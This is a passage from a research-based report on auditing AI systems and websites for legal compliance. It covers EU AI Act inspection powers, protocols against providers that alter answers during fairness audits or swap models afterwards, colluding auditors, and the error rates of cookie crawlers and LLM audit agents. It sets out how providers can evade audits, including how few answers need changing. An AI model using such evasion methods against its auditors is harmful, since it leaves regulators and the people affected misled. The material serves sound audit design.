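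Under the European Commission's text of *Article 92*, the AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model to check compliance if the information it has requested is insufficient, or to investigate EU-wide risks. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, access can extend to the weights, the source code, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and everything the provider's own employees can reach. The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging that would record what the Commission's evaluators do. Charnock and colleagues, by contrast, recommend logging to guard against leaks. Both positions have merit, since a log that protects the company's secrets also shows it what the evaluators are testing. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR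 Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026, text published by the Future of Life Institute) amends the AI Act to let the AI Office copy a company's records, question its staff and order it to preserve data. The AI Office can also appoint outside auditors and recover its enforcement costs from companies that broke the rules, so at least in those cases the company pays but does not choose who examines it.

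*Article 74* of the EU AI Act entitles national authorities to full access to the documentation and the training, validation and testing data of high-risk systems, as far as their work requires it. They can see source code only if they need it to assess compliance and have exhausted other methods or found them insufficient. But these authorities have to wait longer, because the duties they would be checking don't yet apply. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the duties start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Under the Omnibus, a high-risk system already on the market by then will generally be covered only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A hiring tool that a private employer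 buys today could therefore stay outside these rules for years.

Journalists, academics and non-profits have none of these powers. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain documents through the national authority, but everyone else has to persuade a regulator to act. They can do so by filing a complaint, which the AI Office may follow up with its inspection powers even before it opens a formal investigation. A dated record from an outside-in audit would be worth attaching to the complaint.

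## The case for audits that a company cannot tailor its answers to

More access doesn't help an auditor much if the company can recognise the audit and behave differently during it. Supporters of a third view therefore argue that the design of an audit matters as much as the level of access. The risk is greatest in official audits, because regulators usually have to announce them, as Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) point out in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*. A company can give the auditor false answers while its users get the real ones. Meta in effect did this when, according to Reuters, it deleted the scam ads that Japanese regulators' searches would find. A company can also answer honestly and change the model afterwards.

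### How few answers a company has to change

Most research on this problem uses one measure of fairness, the demographic parity gap. This is the difference between the shares of two groups that receive a positive decision. If a hiring tool shortlists 45% of men and 30% of women, the gap is 0.15. In symbols, the tool *h* gives each applicant *X* a 1 (shortlist) or a 0 (reject), *A* records the applicant's group, and the gap is

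d = P(h(X) = 1 | A = 1) − P(h(X) = 1 | A = 0)

The auditor estimates the gap from a limited number of queries and passes the tool if the gap is no larger than a tolerance *ε* in either direction.

*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* works out how many answers a dishonest provider has to alter. Suppose the audit covers 200 men and 200 women. Changing one woman's result from "reject" to "shortlist" raises the women's rate by 1/200 and narrows the gap by 0.005. If the groups differ in size, a change counts for more in the smaller one, where it moves the rate by 1/n_min, n_min being the number of queries about that group. No single change can narrow the gap by more than this. To bring a true gap d_true down to *ε*, the provider therefore needs *m* changes, where

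m ≥ ⌈(|d_true| − ε) × n_min⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. If the tolerance is 0.10 and the true gap is 0.11, the provider has to hide 0.01. In a balanced audit of 400 queries, that takes 0.01 × 200 = 2 changes. Unbalanced audits are even easier to cheat. If only 40 of the 400 queries concern the smaller group, two changes can hide a gap of 0.05, which would take ten changes in a balanced audit.

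### Catching the changes

The auditor can fight back with verification queries, whose true answers the auditor already knows. Suppose the provider alters *m* of the *n* answers, and *k* of the queries are verification queries. If these look like all the others, each has a chance of *m*/*n* of being among those the provider alters. In case the disguise is imperfect, *q* stands for the probability that the provider fails to recognise a verification query and so can't take care to leave it alone. Each verification query then misses the manipulation with probability 1 − *qm*/*n*, and the chance that at least one catches it is

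1 − (1 − qm/n)^k

With a perfect disguise (*q* = 1) and 50 verification queries among 400, the auditor has only about a 22% chance of catching two changes. If the provider had to make 40 changes, the chance would be over 99%. Simply adding verification queries is a poor solution. To have a 95% chance of catching two changes, the auditor would need to know the true answers to about 310 of the 400 queries, and would then hardly need the provider's answers at all. (This figure comes from an exact count, because the formula is only accurate when *k* is small compared with *n*.)

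The paper suggests getting the true answers by querying the provider's public service, or by paying people to label the examples. The public service is a much better source, because if a company gives a regulator a different answer from the one it gives an ordinary user, that is strong evidence of tampering. An outside-in check can therefore strengthen an official audit. Human labels only show what the answer should have been, and a system can get some answers wrong without any tampering. In the paper's own experiments, the models that predicted reoffending were right about two thirds of the time, so a single mismatch with a human label would not prove tampering. But the public can't freely query an employer's screening tool, so an auditor checking one may have to rely on human labels.

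### What the auditor knows beforehand

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues make better use of human labels by counting all the mismatches between the labels and a platform's answers. The auditor collects a set of labelled examples and measures how often good models get them wrong. If the platform's answers differ from the labels much more often than that, the platform is probably altering its answers.

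This works only if the labels stay secret. A platform that knows which answers the auditor would find plausible can choose a set of answers that is both plausible and fair, if one exists. A public benchmark is therefore a poor basis for an audit, however good its labels are.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tested models that predicted employment from US census data and others that recognised features such as a smile in photos of celebrities. To simulate a dishonest platform, they took four established methods for making models fairer and applied them only to the answers the auditor would see. The platform could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points. The researchers then increased the auditor's data from 100 examples to 5,000. In one of the four cases they show, recognising smiles, the amount the platform could hide without detection fell to zero, because good models make few mistakes about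 smiles and extra ones stand out. In the other three, ordinary errors still left room to hide some unfairness.

Hiring is probably more like those three cases, since even experienced recruiters disagree about candidates. Private labels are worth having, but they help least with decisions where people are most likely to dispute what is fair.

### Changing the model after the audit

Honest answers during an audit don't protect anyone if the company replaces the model a week later. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) considers a company that replaces its model after an audit but preserves its answers to the auditor's queries, in case the auditor repeats them.

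How much else the company can change depends on the model's capacity, its ability to fit arbitrary patterns of answers. A simple scoring formula can't change many decisions without also changing some the auditor has seen, but a model with a very large capacity can change every decision the auditor hasn't seen and keep the rest. For a model that can fit any pattern, Godinot and colleagues prove that no way of choosing queries works better than random sampling. If the auditor has queried 10% of each group, the possible parity gaps still span 1.8 of the full range of 2 (from −1 to 1).

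A company might hesitate to choose a hard-to-audit model if it were much less accurate. Godinot and colleagues compared the most accurate and the hardest-to-audit versions of four types of model on three datasets, and in most cases their accuracy differed by less than 1%. On the two larger datasets, the most accurate versions were easy to audit, so an honest company is unlikely to end up with a hard-to-audit model by accident. They conclude that regulators should have more than black-box access or require companies to provide certificates that others can verify.

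Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much unfairness a company can add after an audit. Let *N* be the number of decisions the company would have to reverse to make the gap in acceptance rates between two groups as large as possible. An auditor who checks *B* people can block at most *B* of these reversals. If each group has *s* people, the company can therefore always widen the gap by at least (*N* − *B*)/*s*. Suppose a tool accepts 300 of 500 men and 250 of 500 women, a gap of 0.10. The company could accept the other 200 men and reject the 250 women, so *N* is 450. If the auditor checks the best possible 100 people, the company can reverse the other 350 decisions and widen the gap to 0.80. If the auditor checks the best possible 400, the gap can only reach 0.20.

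These are worst cases. Few employers want to reject as many women as they can, and the real models that Verma and colleagues tested allowed less manipulation than the formula. Auditors also have a simple defence: they can come back later with new questions, which a model that behaves well only on the earlier ones will fail. Outsiders can do this wherever the public can query a system, so these results are a better argument for repeating audits than for giving auditors the weights.

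### Hiding the questions

The protocol in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* lets the provider know that an audit is under way but hides which questions count. With 2,000 job applications, it would work like this:

1. The auditor and the provider agree on the 2,000 applications as a candidate set. Either side can ask for additions or deletions until the set represents the people the tool usually judges.
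2. The provider runs its model on all 2,000 and stores the answers in a table. It sends the auditor a digest, a short code computed from the table, which commits the provider to those answers without revealing them.
3. The auditor picks 400 applications at random and includes a few verification queries.
4. The auditor looks up these answers by private information retrieval, a cryptographic method of reading a database entry without its owner learning which one. For each lookup, the auditor sends an encrypted list with a 1 in the position of the wanted entry and 0 everywhere else. The provider combines this list with its table, without being able to decrypt it, and returns a result that only the auditor can read. The auditor can also check that the table still matches the digest.
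5. The auditor calculates the parity gap from the answers and checks the verification queries.

Each lookup took only about 0.12 seconds, even with a table of one gibibyte, which is far larger than this audit would need. The provider reveals no more answers than in an ordinary audit of 400 queries.

To hide a gap of 0.01, the provider now has to change 10 answers in a balanced candidate set of 2,000, compared with 2 when it knew the 400 queries. The share is the same, so this doesn't in itself make detection more likely. Random sampling helps because a provider that brings the gap in the candidate set exactly down to the limit will still fail about half the time, as some samples will show a larger gap. To pass reliably, it has to bring the gap well below the limit, which means altering a larger share of the answers.

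The paper estimates the effect for a provider that wants to hide half of its gap from an auditor who samples half of the candidate set. These are five of its seven cases, with 50 verification queries:

| Decision and groups compared | Smaller group's share | Changes, ordinary audit | Changes, hidden queries | Detection, ordinary audit | Detection, hidden queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending, by race | 34% | 39 | 156 | 68% | 90% |
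| Reoffending, by gender | 19% | 20 | 79 | 44% | 68% |
| Credit default, by gender | 40% | 38 | 152 | 20% | 36% |
| Credit default, by age | 37% | 34 | 134 | 18% | 33% |
| Hate speech, by language | 8% | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The number of changes roughly quadruples and detection often doubles, but these figures probably overstate the protocol's benefit. The paper's formula gives enough changes to make a pass likely, which may be more than the provider needs. In all seven cases, the formula's safety margin is larger than the tolerance itself, so the calculation has the provider remove the whole gap, although it only had to hide half. The number of changes quadruples because the provider has twice as many answers to cover and a gap twice as large to remove.

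A provider willing to accept a higher risk of failing the audit would make fewer changes. In the reoffending case by race, a rough calculation suggests that about 95 changes would give it an 80% chance of passing. Detection would rise from 68% to about 75%, still well short of 90%. The last row of the table is discouraging even under the paper's own assumptions.

Hiding the queries still prevents the easiest way to cheat and adds very little burden, so a regulator who can require it probably should. But the provider knows all 2,000 candidates, and the protocol doesn't prevent it from correcting its answers for those candidates while treating everyone else as before.

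### Proofs and sealed hardware

Cryptography could also tie the audited model to the one that people use. The company commits to its model by publishing a code that hides the weights but would no longer match if they changed. A zero-knowledge proof then lets the company prove a statement about this model, such as that it produced a certain answer, without revealing anything else. If the company attached such a proof to every answer, users could check that they were getting the model the auditor had examined.

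Similar proofs could cover training data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a scheme in which the company commits to its data and its weights and proves that training on the data produced the weights. Auditors can later request a calculation on either, with a proof that the result is correct. For example, an auditor could learn how many training records concern women without seeing any of them. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) develops proofs of this kind for language models, in which the auditor learns an agreed value and nothing about the weights or the data. Such proofs would remove much of the risk of leaks from inside access, but the auditor would still have to trust the company about where the data came from.

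Even a valid proof can mislead if the company knows the test beforehand. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) show that a company that had already seen the test set could prove over 99% accuracy on it with a model that scored below 30% on fresh data of the same kind. They reviewed nine published schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable.

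Their remedy is to have the company commit to its model before the auditor draws fresh test data, and prove its results afterward. If a model passes a test with 10,000 fresh examples and an error limit of 5%, its true error rate is almost certainly below 9%. The hidden-query protocol lacks this protection because the provider sees the candidate set before it commits to any answers.

Proofs are also slow to generate. According to *zkComposer* (2026), an existing system took 147.7 seconds on a machine with 192 processor cores to generate a proof for 64 tokens (words or parts of words), while producing the response itself took less than a tenth of a second on the same machine. Proving 400 such responses would take about 16 hours. A regulator could tolerate that, but customers won't wait more than two minutes for each reply. For now, proofs are better suited to securing an audit than to assuring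 every user that the model is still the same.

Secure hardware requires less computation. In *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), the company and the auditor load the encrypted model and the encrypted test into a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer that even its operator can't look into. The hardware runs the test and signs a record that links the result to a digital fingerprint of the model. The record goes into a public log. If the company later serves the model from the same kind of hardware, users receive a signed record with each reply and can check that the reply came from the audited model.

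The prototype built by Schnabl and colleagues ran a small Llama 3.1 model for $5.80 per 100,000 tokens. The same model cost $2.61 on a comparable ordinary processor, while a less compressed version on a graphics chip cost $0.12. They expect suitable graphics chips to reduce the overhead to as little as five times. Everyone involved would still have to trust the hardware manufacturer, and Amazon, which supplied the hardware for the prototype, sells AI services of its own.

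### What these designs need from the company

Most of these designs require the company to label a candidate set, compute proofs or move its model onto special hardware, and an outsider can't force it to do so. Private labels and fresh questions are the exceptions. This view is therefore mainly advice for regulators, who can make companies cooperate. The European Commission's power to have a provider's logging switched off is already useful here. Journalists and researchers can get some of the same protection by looking like ordinary customers.

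The designs also assume agreement on what to measure. A hiring tool can have a parity gap of zero and still be unfair, for example if it shortlists the best 30% of men and a random 30% of women. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* shows that its method also works for other measures, such as the gap among qualified applicants only, but for that one the auditor has to know who is qualified. With a chatbot that gives medical advice, someone has to decide whether each answer is dangerous before the auditor can count the dangerous ones. Hidden questions don't help an auditor check process duties, such as risk assessments.

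### Auditors who collude with the company

All the protocols so far rely on an honest auditor. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. In its setting, several auditors, such as hospitals or employers, each have too few cases to audit a language model alone and can't share them because they are confidential. Each auditor queries the model and reports only how many people in each group it asked about and how many of them received a positive decision. Adding up these counts gives an accurate parity gap if everyone is honest, but nobody can check anyone else's figures.

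In one set of experiments, 20 honest auditors worked alongside 1 to 19 colluders, who invented figures to make an unfair model look fair. The model predicted people's occupations from short biographies, and the audit tolerated a fairness gap of up to 0.05. When the true gap was 0.063, one colluder was enough for the model to pass every time. Two colluders were enough even when the gap was 0.272. Averaged over all numbers of colluders, 97% of the audits wrongly declared the model fair.

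Biswas and colleagues compare each auditor's new report with that auditor's own earlier ones. They don't simply ignore auditors whose figures differ from the majority, because honest figures can differ too, as when a hospital's patients differ from an employer's applicants. A report that deviates by *S* standard deviations gets a weight of 1/(1 + *S*)², so a deviation of two standard deviations reduces the weight to one ninth. This catches colluders who keep adjusting their figures to cancel out the honest reports, and it cut the wrong verdicts to 3%, compared with 24% when using the median of the auditors' figures. All the remaining errors involved the model with the smallest gap, which still passed in 20% of the audits with 19 colluders.

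The defence looks weaker against a colluder who reports the same invented rates every round. Honest auditors' figures vary by chance between rounds, which reduces their weight somewhat, so the colluder would look more consistent than they do. Biswas and colleagues point out that such a colluder could no longer adapt to what the others report. It may not need to, because the company knows roughly how large its own gap is and could tell the colluder from the start which figures to send.

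They also assume that colluders don't coordinate with one another and that the company answers the auditors' queries as it would anyone else's. The hidden-query protocol instead assumes that the company may lie but the auditor won't. Neither design's guarantees cover a company that both alters its answers and colludes with an auditor.

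## How often automated compliance crawlers are wrong

A crawler may misread a page, so an audit can reach a wrong verdict even when the auditor is honest and the company hides nothing. Gundelach and Herrmann (2023) point out in *Cookiescanner* that early studies of cookie banners often used automatic detectors without measuring their error rates. The best-documented exception is the crawler by Bouhoula and colleagues, who checked 500 websites by hand and published the errors for each type of violation.

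### From a list of websites to a list of violations

Bouhoula and colleagues took their sites from the Chrome User Experience Report, which ranks websites by their popularity among Chrome users who share browsing data. They listed the most popular sites in 15 countries, 97,090 in total. They visited from German IP addresses, kept sites in eleven languages and successfully crawled 85,443.

The crawler looks for candidate banners by comparing the page with a public list that ad blockers use to hide banners and by picking out elements that lie on top of the rest of the page. It keeps a candidate only if the word "cookie" appears in a sentence with a verb, which rules out footer links such as "cookie policy".

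Next, the crawler uses a small language model, trained on 2,353 labelled button texts, to sort the buttons into accept, reject, close, save, settings and other. If clicking a supposed "reject" button doesn't make the banner disappear, the crawler drops the label. It also opens settings menus. Once a banner has closed, it clears the browser's cookies, because a site that has stored a visitor's choice won't show the banner again.

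The crawler then tries each available choice separately: accepting, rejecting, closing the banner, saving the default settings and doing nothing. Each time, it browses a few random subpages and records the cookies. A second model separates cookies the site needs from those used for analytics or advertising. The crawler treats a site as tracking its visitors only if it finds at least two analytics or advertising cookies. In a test, this rule raised the model's precision from 96.6% to 98.7% and lowered its recall from 98.4% to 91.8%.

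Finally, a decision tree turns these observations into possible violations. If a site sets tracking cookies and has no banner, the crawler reports a missing banner. If there is an accept button but no reject button, it reports a missing reject button. If tracking cookies appear after a click on "reject", it reports an ignored refusal.

The crawler flagged 72.2% of the sites for at least one possible violation. Of the 16,231 sites where it found a reject button, 65.4% probably kept tracking visitors who had clicked it. Sites in the top thousand were more likely to have a banner than sites ranked around 500,000th, but they were also more likely to ignore refusals (70.1% compared with 57.2%).

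### Checking 500 sites by hand

The 500 hand-checked sites are a random sample from the same list. The last two rows of the table cover manipulative design, which isn't always illegal.

| Possible violation | Flagged in the full crawl | Real cases among the 500 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No banner | 32.0% of sites with tracking cookies | 87 | 78.1% | 94.3% |
| No reject button | 56.7% of sites with an accept button | 164 | 91.5% | 65.2% |
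| Tracking after refusal | 65.4% of sites with a reject button | 78 | 90.7% | 62.8% |
| Tracking after the visitor closes the banner | 77.5% of sites with a close button | 31 | 94.7% | 58.1% |
| Tracking before any choice | 73.4% of sites with a banner | 215 | 91.2% | 86.5% |
| Tracking purposes not declared | 26.1% of sites with a banner | 85 | 97.5% | 90.6% |
| Accept button more prominent | 67.7% of sites with both options | 83 | 100% | 72.0% |
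| Site unusable until the visitor answers | 46.5% of sites with a banner | 160 | 100% | 83.8% |

Many of the errors begin with the search for a banner. The crawler never identified anything else as a banner, but it missed 13% of the banners that were there. When it misses a banner on a site that uses tracking cookies, it wrongly reports the site for having no banner. It also can't detect violations in the banner itself, such as a missing reject button. Missed banners therefore lower precision in the first row and recall in most of the others.

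The low recall for missing reject buttons is partly deliberate. Bouhoula and colleagues flag a site only if the crawler has found an accept button, because a crawler that finds no accept button may have failed to read the buttons. Without this condition, recall would rise to 88.2% and precision would fall to 85.6%. On the 500 sites, the crawler would catch about 145 real cases instead of 107, but it would also raise about 24 false flags instead of 10. A regulator with enough staff to check every flag should probably prefer the looser rule, while the stricter rule is better for a published estimate that must be a reliable minimum.

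The manual check counted five of the crawler's reports of ignored refusals as wrong. In one case, the crawler misclassified a close button as a reject button. In the other four, it found the right button, but two public databases didn't list the remaining cookies as tracking cookies. These databases tend to label cookies as necessary, so the crawler may have been right about some of them. Bouhoula and colleagues therefore regard their error rates as a worst case. That is convincing for precision but less so for recall. The people checking by hand skipped cookies that neither database covered, so both the crawler and the manual check may have missed some tracking sites.

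Some of the rates are also based on few cases. The crawler caught 49 of 78 ignored refusals, so its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 52% to 73%.

Bouhoula and colleagues say that courts and regulators cannot base fines directly on the crawler's findings, because someone has to confirm each one by hand. At a precision of 90.7%, nearly 1,000 of the 10,615 sites flagged for ignoring refusals would be false positives.

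### Correcting the count

The crawler flagged 117 of the 500 sites (23.4%) for having no reject button, while the hand check found 164 (32.8%). Applying the correction from the chatbot example to the crawler's count gives the hand-checked figure: 117 × 0.915 / 0.652 = 164. The match is guaranteed here because the rates come from the same 500 sites, but the correction is useful for sites that nobody has checked. In the full crawl, it raises the count of sites without a reject button from 18,949 to about 26,600.

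To correct the 56.7% in the table, an auditor would also need to know how many accept buttons the crawler missed. That percentage is based on the 33,431 sites where the crawler found an accept button, which are the only sites it flags. Many of the cases it missed must be on other sites, where it overlooked the banner or the accept button. Dividing the new figure of 26,600 by 33,431 would give 80%, which is almost certainly too high because the 26,600 would include those other sites.

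Bouhoula and colleagues lower the 32.0% figure for missing banners to 25.0% to allow for false flags. They do not correct for missed cases, which would bring it back up to about 26.5%.

### When violations are rare

As the chatbot example also showed, precision falls as violations become rarer. How far it falls depends on the crawler's false-positive rate, meaning the share of compliant sites that it wrongly flags. Here that was 10 of 336, or 3%. (Bouhoula and colleagues also report an average "false positive rate" of 9.4%, but they mean the share of flags that were wrong.)

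If the crawler keeps the same recall and false-positive rate, it will produce these results for every 10,000 sites:

| Sites in violation | Real cases flagged | Compliant sites flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,280 (32.8%) | 2,140 | 200 | 91.5% |
| 1,000 (10%) | 652 | 268 | 71% |
| 200 (2%) | 130 | 292 | 31% |
| 50 (0.5%) | 33 | 296 | 10% |

At 2%, more than two thirds of the flagged sites have done nothing wrong. The simple correction also breaks down, because it uses a precision measured when violations were common. At a prevalence of 2%, the crawler flags 422 sites. Multiplying by 91.5% and dividing by 65.2% gives 592 violations, nearly three times the true number. A better formula uses the false-positive rate, which doesn't depend directly on how common violations are:

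prevalence = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

The crawler flagged 4.22% of sites. Correcting for its false-positive rate of 2.98% and true-positive rate of 65.2%, the estimated share of sites breaking the rule is (4.22 − 2.98) / (65.2 − 2.98), or 2%. But the false-positive rate comes from only ten errors, and the actual rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4% to 5.4%. The estimate would be 4.4% with the lowest of these rates and negative with the highest. An auditor couldn't tell from the crawl alone whether about one site in 25 was breaking the rule or none at all.

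Inspectors can still check all 422 flagged sites, and they would need about three inspections to find each real case, compared with 50 if they picked sites at random. A second crawler with the same error rates would help if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. Keeping only the sites that both flagged would leave about 85 real cases and 9 false ones. In practice, two crawlers that rely on the same translation service or the same list of banners will often make the same mistakes.

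*Breaking the Illusion* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) presents Cosmic, a tool that checks whether web forms, such as newsletter sign-ups, obtain valid consent under the GDPR. A language model reads the privacy policy and finds the form, and logical rules then determine whether the form breaks the law. The researchers checked 150 forms by hand and found that three failed to say who was responsible for the data. Cosmic flagged all three, but it also flagged three compliant forms, apparently because the company's name appeared only in a logo. Half of its flags were therefore wrong, even though it correctly cleared 98% of the compliant forms.

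Li and colleagues report that Cosmic detects 98.6% of violations on average. That average gives equal weight to seven types of violation, three of which had only one real case each among the 150 tested forms. The tested forms also seem to differ from those in the main crawl. Cosmic flagged pre-ticked consent boxes on 8% of the tested forms but on only 1.4% of the roughly 3,600 forms in the crawl. It flagged forms for not naming the responsible company in 4% of the test set and 12.2% of the crawl. Gaps this large would be very unlikely if the 150 forms were a random sample of those in the crawl, so the error rates may not hold for the crawl as a whole.

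### How definitions and samples move the result

A crawler can make few errors by its own standard and still produce a very different result from another crawler. In 2020, Matte, Bielova and Santos reported that 5% of sites using a common advertising-industry consent framework ignored refusals. Bouhoula and colleagues repeated the measurement on sites with the same framework and found that 81.9% did.

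Most of this gap probably comes from how the studies defined a violation. The 2020 study checked the record of the visitor's choice, so it counted a violation when someone clicked "reject" and the site stored "accept". Bouhoula and colleagues checked which cookies the site set. A site that correctly records a refusal and then tracks the visitor anyway passes the first test but fails the second. The second test is more relevant to a visitor who doesn't want to be tracked, but the first may be more useful for finding out whether the consent software works. Part of the gap may also come from sites changing between the two studies.

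The choice of sites has a smaller but still substantial effect. Using the same crawler and definition, Bouhoula and colleagues found ignored refusals on 55.2% of sites using the consent platform Cookiebot, 65.4% of all sites with a reject button and 81.9% of those using the industry framework. Researchers often study a single platform because its banners all work the same way, which makes a crawler easier to build, but their result may be more than ten percentage points above or below the overall rate.

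In *Navigating Cookie Consent Violations Across the Globe*, Tang, Bui and Shin (2025) found at least one violation on 96.2% of the sites they visited from Ireland, while Bouhoula and colleagues found one on 72.2% from Germany. Again, the definitions differ. Tang and colleagues count any cookie missing from the banner's list as a violation, and they found such cookies on 90% of sites. Bouhoula and colleagues don't count these, because privacy law doesn't require a site to list each cookie. Tang and colleagues also report an ignored refusal if a site uses even one rejected cookie. They pooled ten visits to each site, which nearly always gives a higher figure than a single visit because each extra visit is another chance to catch a violation.

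### Language, location and subpages

Languages other than English cause errors and shrink the sample. Bouhoula and colleagues dropped Greek sites because their translation software turned the Greek for "Accept all cookies" into "Cookie policy". Tang and colleagues began with the world's 20,000 most popular sites and kept 10,436 that loaded and had an English homepage. Li and colleagues cut their sample from 12,355 sites to 5,823 by removing those that weren't in English or had no privacy policy. These studies therefore provide little evidence about sites in smaller languages, where a company may also have taken less care over its notices.

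Gundelach and Herrmann tested five banner detectors on the same 1,000 hand-labelled sites. Precision was between 97% and 100% for all five, but recall ranged from 58% to 96%. The simplest approach, which searched the page for the word "cookie" and worked outwards from there, did best. A language model trained on English banners did worst, and more than half of the banners it missed were in other languages. It recognised the missed English ones when the researchers pasted in the text, so an earlier step had failed to pass those banners to the model.

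The scanner's search for reject options failed for a different reason. It clicked each button and compared screenshots, assuming that "accept" and "reject" would lead to the same page. It found only 93 of 246 reject options, mainly because advertisements and pop-ups changed between visits.

A site may also show different banners to visitors from different places. Tang and colleagues visited the same sites from eight places, and visitors from Michigan, which has no general privacy law, received roughly three times as many third-party cookies as those from Ireland. Consent platforms let site owners set different rules for different regions, including whether to offer a "reject all" button. An auditor therefore needs an IP address in the place whose law is at issue, and Dimova and colleagues didn't have one for their archived pages.

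This difference barely shows in some measures. The share of sites with at least one violation was between 96% and 98% in all eight places, because nearly every site had at least one undeclared cookie. Ignored refusals were less common from Australia (80.7% of sites) than from Ireland (86.1%), although sites set more cookies for Australian visitors. The lower figure doesn't mean that sites respect Australians' choices more, because under the study's definitions a site can ignore a refusal only for a cookie it has declared. Violations involving undeclared cookies fall into another category. A site that starts declaring all its cookies but changes nothing else will therefore appear to ignore more refusals.

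What a crawler finds also depends on which pages it opens. An embedded YouTube video may set cookies that never appear on the homepage. Bouhoula and colleagues cite earlier work in which browsing subpages increased the number of cookies by 36%. Tang and colleagues also visited random subpages. When they rechecked a sample of 40 sites by hand, they could confirm 92.1% of the cookies the crawler had found despite a refusal. They think the rest may not have appeared because they opened different subpages the second time. If so, some apparent false positives were real violations that they could not reproduce. This is a good reason to save the full record of each visit. They checked only sites that the crawler had flagged, so they could not measure recall.

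All these crawlers visit sites as new visitors without an account, so their error rates don't apply to pages behind a login. Many AI systems are behind a login, including chatbots in customer portals and tools that only employees can use.

### Language models as judges of compliance

Older crawlers follow fixed rules and use small models trained for a single task. Since 2025, researchers have increasingly used general-purpose language models to do the reading and sometimes the browsing.

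*PrivAudit* (Dawoud, Krishnamurthy and Aggarwal, 2026) used GPT-4o to read 933 privacy policies and record what each said about rights under California's privacy law. On 100 policies that the researchers labelled by hand, GPT-4o's answers matched their labels 97% of the time, compared with 92% for Gemini and 91% for GPT-3.5. In a separate check, 2–5% of the models' outputs included made-up details, such as a way to opt out that wasn't in the policy.

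To test whether such errors could have affected their conclusions, Dawoud and colleagues randomly changed 5% of the labels and repeated the analysis, 1,000 times over. Nine of the ten significant differences they had found between companies covered by the law and other companies remained in almost every run. Flipping 5% of yes-or-no labels at random shrinks any difference between two groups by a tenth on average, so the test can show whether random errors would hide a real difference, but not whether the model's errors created a false one. That could happen if, for example, the model invented opt-outs more often when a policy mentioned California's law, since covered companies' policies probably mention it more.

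Dawoud and colleagues also compared what the policies promised with what the sites did. Among covered companies that said they honoured Global Privacy Control, a browser signal that asks sites not to sell or share the visitor's data, 39% set just as many advertising cookies with the signal as without it. This comparison is a good way to choose sites for inspection, but an error in reading the policy or measuring the site's behaviour can create a false mismatch. Only 29% of covered companies were recorded as making this promise, so if the model misread 3% of policies in each direction, about 7% of those companies never made it. The researchers treat mismatches as leads for manual review, not as proof of a violation.

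Sun, Vekaria and Nithyanand (2026), in *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits*, used the model for more tasks. Their GPT-5-based agent visited the websites of data brokers, which trade in personal data. It looked for the form that lets Californians request their own data and judged whether the design obstructed them in any of eight ways. The researchers had audited 100 of the 456 sites themselves, so they could compare the agent's results with their own.

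The agent's accuracy depended heavily on how its instructions were worded. When it received only the task and the definitions, its precision was 61.0% and its recall 60.1%. Telling it to act as an auditor made it flag more violations, which raised recall to 73.3% but lowered precision to 49.9%, so about half of its flags were wrong. Adding worked examples and asking for step-by-step reasoning brought precision to 88.0% and recall to 74.4%. These last figures are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers based many of the examples on the same 100 sites they used for the test.

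They also leave out the sites where the agent failed. It reported finishing 95% of the 100 tasks, but the true figure was 87%. If the unfinished sites had as many problems as the rest, the agent found only about 65% of all problems. It finished 79% of the tasks on the remaining 356 sites. CAPTCHAs and other security measures caused about a quarter of all failures. Sun and colleagues counted cases where the agent couldn't find the form as technical failures, although a form that is impossible to find may be the worst obstruction.

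Errors also varied by type of problem, which affects the ranking. These are five of the eight types, with the simple correction applied to the agent's results on the 356 sites:

| Problem | Flagged | Precision | Recall | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary barriers, such as demanding a government ID | 48.6% | 91.3% | 85.7% | 52% |
| Instructions in an unexpected place | 34.5% | 93.3% | 75.7% | 43% |
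| Hidden information | 21.1% | 85.0% | 40.5% | 44% |
| Instructions scattered across pages | 20.1% | 61.5% | 72.7% | 17% |
| Distracting elements more prominent than the form | 20.0% | 84.0% | 100% | 17% |

In the raw figures, hidden information looks about as common as distracting elements. After correction, it is more than twice as common and not far behind unnecessary barriers. The agent did well when the evidence was on a single screen, but it often missed information inside expandable sections. The corrected figures are rough because they assume that the error rates from the 100 sites also hold for the other 356, but they are still better than the raw ones for deciding what a regulator should investigate first.

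People don't always agree on what counts as obstruction either. When two researchers independently labelled the first 20 sites, their agreement, adjusted for chance, was 52%. After they discussed their differences, it rose to 74% on the next 20. Some of the agent's "errors" are therefore cases where a second person might have agreed with the agent. Sun and colleagues suggest letting the agent mark such cases as uncertain instead of forcing a yes or no.

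The agent cost about $0.52 per site, so checking a list as long as Bouhoula and colleagues' would cost around $50,000. Their crawler processed 300 sites an hour on one desktop computer. For simple questions, such as whether a banner has a reject button, their older approach may well be good enough. Language models are most useful where the auditor has to follow several steps or interpret a long text. Sun and colleagues recommend using their agent to sort cases and having people decide the borderline ones.

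Companies have since replaced GPT-4o and GPT-5 with stronger models, which will probably make fewer reading mistakes. But human judges will still disagree, and sites that block automated visitors will still block these models. Auditors who switch to a newer model should repeat the hand check, because changing the instructions alone raised the agent's precision from 50% to 88%.

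## Whether AI labels, chatbot notices and watermarks can be checked from outside

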